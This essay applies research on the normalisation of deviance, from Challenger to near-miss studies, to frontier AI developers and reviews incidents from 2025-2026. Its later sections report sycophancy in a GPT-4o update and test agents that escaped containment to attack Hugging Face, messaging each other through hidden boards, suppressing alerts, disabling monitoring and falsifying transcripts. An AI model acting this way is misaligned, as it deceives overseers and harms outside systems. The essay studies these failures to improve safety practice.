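Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers expected them to survive a flight undamaged. When a ring first came back damaged, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters concluded that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, and judged the risk acceptable. *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), calls this the critical decision because it became a precedent. Over the following years, the group accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because nothing bad has followed so far.

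Vaughan, who worked from documents in the US National Archives, rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule. By her account, NASA's managers followed every launch rule. If they had believed the cold morning was dangerous, they could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F (4 to 10°C). The engineers who opposed the final launch, from the booster contractor Morton Thiokol, had recommended earlier flights despite damaged rings.

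The warnings were harder to interpret at the time than in hindsight. Engineers would find damage, correct a cause such as lint on a ring, and then see several flights without damage. The worst damage before 1986 followed three freezing nights in January 1985, but many other things had also caused damage, and nobody expected such a cold spell again. By mid-1985, rings were eroding on every flight. Engineers had introduced a procedure that positioned the rings better but increased erosion, so they took the regular erosion as a sign that they understood the joint.

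NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself, and after the fourth flight it declared the shuttle "operational", meaning that the test period was over. From then on, schedule pressure meant that engineers who had figures showing the boosters were safe to fly could not halt flights to find out why the rings were eroding. An AI developer might similarly treat a model as a finished product once customers depend on it.

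On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But their charts also showed damage from the warmest launch and included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. NASA's managers challenged the analysis, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Vaughan thinks that in hindsight the engineers' hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, even though NASA was right to want numbers before approving one.

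NASA had treated its uneventful launches as general reassurance when it could have used them as data. According to Ranney (2012), in *Blind Spots in Learning and Inference*, the discussion that evening concentrated on two damaged flights, one in cool weather and one in warm. Nobody plotted the undamaged flights as well until after the disaster, although comparing the two groups is the obvious way to find out whether cold matters.

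### Trimming the margin after each success

In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe a related process they call fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Repeated success makes them more confident of the next success, so they keep adjusting the system in ways that make success less likely, until something serious fails.

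Suppose a developer's first release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that after each uneventful release its managers shorten the safety tests enough to raise the risk by a fifth. There is a 77% chance that the first ten releases all go well. If they do, the eleventh has a risk of about 6%, even though the developer's record looks better than ever.

People can also reduce a safety margin by changing what counts as a failure. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the disaster, gives the example of cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. Similarly, when erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, officials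 claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that something was wrong.

### What 20 uneventful releases can show

If every release has the same chance p of causing a disaster, and the releases are independent, the chance that 20 in a row are uneventful is (1 − p)²⁰. To see what such a record rules out, one can look for the value of p at which so good a run would happen only 5% of the time:

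(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

After 20 uneventful releases, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 14% per release. The record is good evidence against a higher risk, but it can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 uneventful releases, or almost 25 years at one a month.

NASA's managers were far more confident in the shuttle than its flight record justified. Feynman reported that they put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. After 24 safe launches, the 95% upper bound on that chance was about 12%. The record was consistent with the engineers' estimate, which implied a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all go well. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe launches.

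A clean record is some evidence of safety, so it is reasonable to find it mildly reassuring but a mistake to treat it as proof. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer's safeguards are equally likely to be weak, with a 5% chance of disaster per release, or strong, with a 0.1% chance. After 20 uneventful releases, she should lower her probability that they are weak from 50% to about 27%. If weak safeguards instead meant a 1% chance of disaster per release, she should lower it only to about 45%.

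All these figures assume that one release is much like another. That is a poor assumption for frontier AI, where each model is usually more capable than the last and more people use it. To allow for this, write the chance of disaster at release i as 1 − exp(−h(i)), where h(i), the hazard, changes by a constant factor g each time:

h(i) = h(1) · g^(i−1)

After 20 uneventful releases, the 95% upper bound on the sum of their hazards is about 3, because a sum of 3 would leave only about a 5% chance, exp(−3), that all 20 were uneventful. One can use this bound to calculate the bound for the next release.

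| Change in hazard from one release to the next | 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster at release 21 |
|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 4% |
| Stays the same | 14% |
| Rises by 20% | 46% |

If the hazard rises by 20% with each release, the bound never drops below about 45%, however many uneventful releases there are, because the growth in hazard cancels out what the longer record adds.

A developer may reply that its safeguards are improving faster than its models' ability to do harm, which would put it in the first row. That may be true, but the developer needs other evidence to show it, because the same clean record fits every row.

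Commercial success makes a developer's releases less alike. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, so its rapid growth probably gave its latest models far more chances to do harm than its models had a year earlier. If a developer's sales are flat, its record is more relevant to its next release. Success can therefore lengthen a developer's record, by paying for more releases, but also make the older part of that record less relevant.

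### Near misses that people count as successes

A firm can learn about its risks before a disaster by studying near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. Feynman pointed out that if the space shuttle's real risk was not tiny, a reasonable number of flights would produce near failures, and the shuttle's flights had produced them.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people recognise near misses as warnings. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure, although only luck separates a near miss from a failure.

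Dillon and Tinsley then examined how near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, described in an online supplement, participants saw data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose a riskier option than the others.

This choice could be rational, since someone who hears that a system has survived several scares might reasonably lower her estimate of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If the same is true at AI developers, asking staff to estimate a risk may not reveal the problem. The official estimate could stay at 5% for a year while the people who quote it become more willing to take the risk.

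Experience doesn't seem to stop people from judging decisions by their results. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which pilots judged simulated flights this way.

NASA's responses to two similar events show how much an outcome can affect the scrutiny that follows. In 2002, the shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but returned safely, and NASA investigated very little, according to strategy+business. The next year, lost foam led to the destruction of *Columbia* and the deaths of its seven astronauts. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

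Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, looked for this pattern across the world's orbital launch industry from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. This is useful evidence for premise 5 because it covers a whole industry and not just famous disasters. But a failed launch is hard to miss, whereas an AI developer may never hear of a fraud that its model made possible, so it could learn less from its failures than a rocket company does.

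BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed more significant. This suggests another way commercial success could lead to premise 5. If executives of a fast-growing developer talk mainly about growth, their staff may count a near miss as a good release. But high revenue doesn't prevent executives from talking about safety too.

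### Four mechanisms applied to AI developers

In September 2026, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that frontier AI developers are already drifting the way NASA did. They compared *Challenger* with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They took four mechanisms from research on organisational failure. Each was prominent in at least one of these cases, and they argued that AI developers combine all four. They also think a company can complete every safety process and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes.

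| Mechanism | Main past case | Claim about AI developers | Main support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger* | People who urge caution must prove their case | Theory and general writing about AI races |
| False assurance from prior success | *Challenger* | Each generation released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend | Evidence that tests miss bad behaviour; analogy for how staff respond |
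| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island | Safety findings may not reach or influence the people who decide on releases | Statements by researchers who left |
| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | The published policies |

The claim about oversight has the best documentary support, since the developers' policies are public. At Boeing, company employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the FAA, and Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI. But "erosion" is a doubtful word, because they also describe AI governance as embryonic, and oversight that has barely begun cannot have eroded much.

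Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" refers to something narrower than hiding bad news. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that everyone at NASA knew about the damaged rings, but senior reviewers failed to see how serious the damage was because they depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis. The departures that Barkett and colleagues cite are weak evidence of structural secrecy. A researcher who resigns because her company put products ahead of safety may well have told its leaders everything and lost the argument, so her resignation is better evidence of production pressure or a deliberate choice.

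For production pressure itself, Barkett and colleagues rely heavily on a 2014 book, a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race and a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of AI races. All three predate the current market, so none can show who has to prove what when a developer decides on a release today.

False assurance is the mechanism closest to premise 5, but the evidence covers only part of the claim. Barkett and colleagues cite research showing that models can pass tests and still behave badly in ways the tests weren't designed to detect. They also mention the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which shows that containment failed, but not that earlier successes had made anyone careless. They cite a 2021 report for their claim that each uneventful generation makes stricter standards harder to defend.

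More direct evidence may come from researchers who left frontier developers between 2024 and 2026, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. According to Barkett and colleagues, several accounts from such researchers describe standards slipping as releases went by without visible trouble. This matches premise 5 almost exactly. But people who resign over safety are not representative of staff, and Barkett and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of the accounts to future research.

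They acknowledge these limits and write that "consistency is not proof". A developer that rewrites its safety policy might be drifting, or it might have learned that the old policy was a bad one. They propose to distinguish the two by dating the changes. Revisions that follow new safety information would suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, would suggest drift. This is a good test, although a safety incident and a rival's release can easily fall in the same month. Anthropic's decision to lower its confidence in its risk assessment because some tests had saturated would count as learning.

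In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. (AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy.) The lessons are that organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and let operators or users take the blame.

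Two examples bear directly on premise 5. Boeing told regulators that a flight-control system was safe on the 737 MAX because it had worked well on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI developer makes the same kind of argument if it cites an older model's record to defend a new one. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues attribute this partly to a culture that rejected information threatening the bank's growth. The bank is a closer parallel to a successful AI developer than NASA is.

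Their evidence about AI is thinner. They describe a well-documented healthcare model that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a measure of illness. This example shows poor risk perception, but not drift after a run of successes. They also list safety reviews that cannot veto a release as a symptom in AI, but do not document a case at any particular developer.

### The trouble with studying only disasters

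Barkett and colleagues' three cases, like those of Seagate and Polaroid, all ended badly, so they can't show how often drift leads to disaster, or even that it raises the risk. If 900 of 1,000 organisations drift, and 1% of those that drift and 1% of those that don't have a disaster, nine of the ten disasters will follow drift. An investigator who studies only those ten will probably blame drift, although it made no difference to the risk.

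Barkett and colleagues accept that their three cases do not show how often drift ends in failure. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, which rarely happens at organisations that haven't failed. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it examined, including healthcare, rail, and oil and gas. This finding makes drift at AI developers more plausible, but it also suggests that much drift never ends in catastrophe.

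Much of premise 5 still holds despite the objection. The premise is about how people interpret a clean record, and the near-miss experiments support it without depending on any disaster. The calculation about 20 releases also doesn't depend on how often drift ends badly. The case studies describe in detail how competent people who follow the rules can persuade themselves to accept a growing danger.

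Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, and came to accept only ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. This suggests that an AI developer is also most likely to go wrong on ambiguous problems. It would probably withdraw a model that had plainly caused a disaster, but it is more likely to get used to a filter that fails now and then, or a kind of complaint that arrives every week and has never led to anything serious.

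## Warnings and responses at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

NASA's engineers got used to an ambiguous sign, and the first well-documented case at an AI developer also began with one. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought a new version of a ChatGPT model felt slightly off, but they had no measurements to support this, and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

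OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had mostly gone well. But expert testers, who spent time with the model to judge its behavior, had doubts. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

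OpenAI noticed the internal warning sign in time but misinterpreted it. The people who decided on the launch knew about the testers' unease but apparently did not consider the harm behind it, so they missed the risk rather than accepted it.

Misleading approval from users persuaded OpenAI to launch the model. Their approval had probably also helped cause the problem, because the company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings record whether someone liked an answer, and people often like being told they are right. A company can collect a lot of feedback from outsiders and still learn nothing about a hazard if it asks them only whether they like the product.

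A small trial is also poor at finding rare harms. Suppose that flattery would seriously hurt one user in 10,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so that would be 50,000 people. A trial with 10,000 users would include one such person on average, and about 37% of the time it would include none. Even if the trial did include someone who was hurt, she might still give the model a thumbs-up.

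OpenAI mentions no deadline, sales target or rival in its account, so there is no documented commercial pressure in the usual sense. But the trial measured whether users preferred the new version and how they used it, which any company selling a product wants to know. Nobody had built an equally convenient measure of emotional harm. This gives some support to premise 3, since OpenAI had numbers on the product's popularity when it made the decision, but only impressions from the testers who had doubts.

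The case also illustrates premise 1. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery can do far more damage to someone asking whether to cut off her family than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The risk had grown because of how people used the product, while the product was doing well.

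OpenAI responded quickly once the update was out. It watched early usage for two days, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version on the Monday. It also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight US states were suing the company by November 2026. Their allegations, that ChatGPT hurts children and encourages paranoia in adults, concern much more than one update.

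### Seven weeks of signs before the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on 26 August, which together give unusually precise dates.

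| Date in 2026 | Sign | Origin | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Internal | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | Internal | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
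| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Internal | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | External | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert concerned OpenAI's own systems | Internal | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

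Every sign in this table that came before the harm to Hugging Face was internal, so the case is limited evidence about the claim, which concerns external signs. Hugging Face's announcement was external, and it still mattered on 16 July because agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems until the 19th. OpenAI noticed the announcement within a day but read it as a customer would, as a sign that its own data might have been affected. It found the connection only after its own alert three days later.

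Responses to the earlier signs failed at different steps. In late May, a team noticed that agents were doing two things OpenAI had tried to prevent, but this did not lead to a wider response. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders worked out that the agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but still judged that the test could go on. The agents' task in the test was to hack things, which may have made hacking look normal.

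In early July, OpenAI staff removed the agents' access, closed the weaknesses they had found and told the maker of the affected software about one of them. But they treated the event mainly as a software fault. The leaders in charge of the response did not grasp that agents were cooperating with one another, although the staff who responded on 27 June had identified the message board eight days earlier. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate and another way out. This fits Levinthal and March's idea of nested learning, because a competent repair at a low level removed the pressure to ask whether the tests should be running at all.

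People at Nokia kept bad news from executives out of fear, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff were afraid. A simpler explanation is that the team in May had no rule about whom to inform. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame it deserves. The company wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report that they "could have". Sabin (2026) was blunter, reporting in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

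OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work and in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the safeguards used in OpenAI's commercial products. When OpenAI later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

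OpenAI's models had better safeguards when working for customers than during testing. Resource dependence theory would predict this, since customers can leave and Hugging Face's users had no influence over OpenAI. But OpenAI also had a good technical reason to test the models without restraints, because it wanted to learn what they could do and choose suitable safeguards before release. Because these were safety tests, stopping them may have seemed less careful than continuing.

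OpenAI was already aware of this general type of hazard. In February and March 2026, it took part in an outside assessment of the risk that AI agents inside frontier developers might act against their developers' intentions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which also covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A week later, a team at OpenAI saw agents doing something of this kind, but the company did not identify the event as an example of that risk.

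### Warnings from employees and strangers

OpenAI's reports do not mention deadlines. The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from e-mails that *The New York Times* saw and described in September. Business Standard reprinted the opening of the *Times* article in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

Months before the break-in, two employees wrote to top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

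If this is accurate, the warning reached executives with the power to respond, but they replied about the release date and failed to act on it. They seem more likely to have accepted the risk than missed it, though that depends on whether they considered what poorly monitored models might do or thought only about the schedule. The published part of the exchange does not show which.

The e-mails are stronger evidence than the employees' recollections would be, because they date from before the break-in. But their connection to the break-in is less direct than the timing suggests. The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch date depended directly on it. GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests and played a smaller part. The executives' hurry may have led OpenAI to monitor all its models lightly, but that is an inference.

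Independent security researchers had also warned OpenAI. They told the *Times* that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, and others that would have let them read the company's code and users' chats. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their warnings. This is the clearest external warning sign in the OpenAI record. It concerned the company's defences against intruders rather than its models' behaviour, but a firm with weak defences is also likely to have trouble containing its own agents.

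In September, researchers used a rival's model to reach OpenAI's internal systems in less than three days, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026).

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises more of the *Times* article in Chinese. Joshua Saxe, a security expert at another company, thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast in four years and cared more about beating rivals than about protecting itself. Saxe combined two separate causes, growth and rivalry. Employees said that OpenAI's president and its head of information security made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

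OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately when researchers send it a flaw. The last claim contradicts the researchers' account, and outsiders cannot check it without the dates of the messages. Pusateri also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster. In November, OpenAI announced that an outside security firm would help its staff look for weaknesses.

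Some of the concerns long predate OpenAI's wealth. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff were raising them before ChatGPT existed.

### What METR found and what California alleges

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the break-in. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

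These findings describe the danger well but reveal little about how OpenAI responded to it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair. METR therefore could not establish who had ignored which warnings. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which it had not seen before publication.

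On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Boone, Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

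The word "foreseeable" suggests that OpenAI missed a risk, while "knowingly" suggests that it accepted one. The events of May and June fit a missed risk better, but the executives' reply about the release date fits an accepted one. A court could require OpenAI to produce the internal messages that would show whether the company missed the risk or accepted it, but by early December no court had ruled on the allegations.

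OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening safeguards. Incidents at other companies partly support OpenAI's reply.

### Break-outs at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes them to both human error and bad behaviour by the models. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They saw evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and recklessly continued. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

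In these cases, the models could find internal evidence that the systems were real, so a person or a monitoring program reading along might have spotted it too. Nobody seems to have done so in time. According to 杨's summary, the attacks that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed happened without the companies' knowledge. These three companies therefore failed to notice the signs, whereas OpenAI's staff had noticed a good deal by the end of June.

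No published e-mail or testimony ties Anthropic's incidents to a deadline or a sales target. The company was growing very fast at the time, but so were its models' abilities, and a firm with no revenue can also misconfigure a test. Anthropic classified the behaviour as misaligned, although it could have blamed only the faulty set-up. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in the four cases.

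OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face accident on 21 July, and Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days later. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have re-examined its own tests after hearing about it. If so, an external warning prompted a review, as it should, but only after the harm had occurred.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Public accounts do not establish who at either company had an earlier warning, so these cases provide little evidence about how fast either company responds.

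Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had the same kind of accident within a few months, despite differences in their businesses. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic was growing extremely fast by selling AI and OpenAI was growing more slowly. This suggests a shared cause, such as running more capable models in test environments designed for weaker ones. Success may still have affected how quickly each company noticed, but the accidents are poor evidence that it did.

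### Two pauses and a model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI's conduct after July fits the claim less well. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). The pause affected models that OpenAI planned to sell. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

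This response was costly, but it was short and came after the harm. On 3 September, a week after promising to monitor its models' reasoning more closely, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a new model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter that OpenAI itself had disclosed the model to be "less monitorable". Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts shared the concern, and that OpenAI's agents had also been using a German wiki as a message board. According to the senator's letter, outside researchers, not OpenAI, had found the agents' messages there.

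The second pause is better evidence of responsiveness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it lasted from 20 September to 1 October and was prompted by a research model gaining limited internet access. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. In late May, tests had continued after a team saw forbidden internet access. Four months later, a similar sign led to an eleven-day halt, although there was no known harm to anyone outside the company.

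The two signs were not identical, and OpenAI's leaders knew about the second one. Still, the comparison suggests that the company had learned to treat a near miss as a warning, but only after a real break-in. The students and NASA staff in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments mostly failed to treat near misses this way.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

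Of OpenAI's responses, this one is the strongest evidence against premise 4. OpenAI acted before release, and therefore before any customers were harmed, when it badly needed a better product. It had released a model in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but in September 2026 it held one back because of its own tests. However, the second warning was much clearer, and both came from inside the company, so neither decision shows how OpenAI would treat an equally serious warning from an outsider.

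Other decisions in the same period point the other way. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). If the researchers had leaked secrets, a careful company might have fired them too. But employees who see only that critics lost their jobs may keep the next warning to themselves, as Nokia's middle managers did. OpenAI also broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. That might spread the group's knowledge through the company or leave nobody clearly responsible for assessing those risks.

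### When a public warning counts as a response

The September pledges to slow down followed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). All four had clearly noticed the danger and judged it serious.

Responsiveness also includes acting on a hazard, and talking about it only sometimes counts as acting. A warning counts when the danger is outside the company's control and the people warned can do something about it. In its August account of the break-in, OpenAI warned that other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, would soon have similar abilities. Banks and hospitals can use that information to strengthen their defences, and OpenAI could not have protected them from those models by changing its own tests.

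A call for the whole industry to slow down is different, because the speaker controls part of what he is warning about. A reasonable test is whether the company then accepts a burden or limit it would otherwise have avoided. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November decision to postpone training its next model both meet this test. Endorsing a slowdown in principle is not enough, although a leader who does so publicly may find it harder to refuse one later.

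A company can also warn about AI risk in general and still miss a specific sign of it, because different people are responsible for each. In June 2026, OpenAI's executives were worried about AI in general, and the company warned publicly that frontier AI was advancing faster than regulation. On 27 June, its on-call staff, who were looking at one alert, decided that a test in which agents were escaping their restrictions could continue. A company's public statements are therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a specific sign.

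All these calls also came after the summer's break-ins, though no larger disaster had happened. Whether it is fairer to call them late or early depends on whether the companies keep to them.

### What the known cases can show

Outsiders know about these cases because something went wrong, a company decided to publish, or somebody leaked. The number of known failures doesn't show what share of serious warning signs a developer misses. Suppose one developer receives 100 such signs in a year and acts in time on 95, while another receives ten and acts in time on five. Each has five failures that might reach the newspapers, though the first missed 5% of its signs and the second missed half.

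The sample also depends on how open each company is. OpenAI published a detailed chronology that its critics could use against it, and a more secretive company would have given them less material. But in September, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) told Altman that OpenAI's answer to his questions was insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs he had requested. METR's investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

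Some of the records may also be wrong or incomplete. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Even well-informed people did not expect an attack of this kind. One of METR's investigators, whose job is to think about such risks, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her. It would be unfair to expect an engineer on call on 27 June to have predicted that 700 agents would attack another company two weeks later.

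OpenAI had forbidden certain agents to use the internet, and in May a team saw agents using it. This was a failure of containment regardless of what happened next, and recognizing it required no prediction. Hindsight makes the warning signs look more dramatic than they were, but the employees' e-mails were written before the break-in, and testers were uneasy about GPT-4o before the harm occurred.

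These cases do not establish whether commercial success caused the slow responses. The only documented sign of haste is the executives' reply about releasing models on time. A company may hurry to meet a release date because it is successful and wants to stay so, but also because it is losing to a rival or running short of money, and the e-mails do not show which motive applied. The GPT-4o case comes closest to the claimed mechanism, because evidence that users liked the update outweighed a warning. But that evidence concerned the popularity of one update, not the company's revenue.

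The order of events at OpenAI also gives the claim little support. The company missed its warning signs between May and July, while its revenue was growing, and became more careful from August onwards. By the end of November, its revenue had been flat for about two months. Both pauses began before this flat period, and the break-in is a much more obvious reason for them than weaker sales, though someone who saw only the beginning and the end might conclude otherwise. Caution may even have contributed to the weak sales, since in September OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to sell in October.

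## Rival explanations: racing, shortage of money, deliberate choice and old habits

OpenAI might have missed the signs of May and June 2026 even if its sales had been poor. It may have been hurrying to keep up with a rival or short of money. Its executives may have decided to take the risk, or the company may always have been careless about security. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and success could have played a part alongside any of them. To find out whether success matters, we need to look for cases where the explanations predict different outcomes.

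The best data on company finances and safety come from studies of airlines, mines and factories, not AI developers. Most of these studies measure accidents rather than how firms respond to warnings.

### Whether richer firms are safer

If shortage of money is the cause, a developer responds late because it can't spare the staff to investigate or can't afford to delay a product. Growth should then speed up its response, because growth brings slack, whereas the causal claim predicts that growth will slow it down.

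Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. After allowing for the number and length of flights and other factors, Rose found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with about 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

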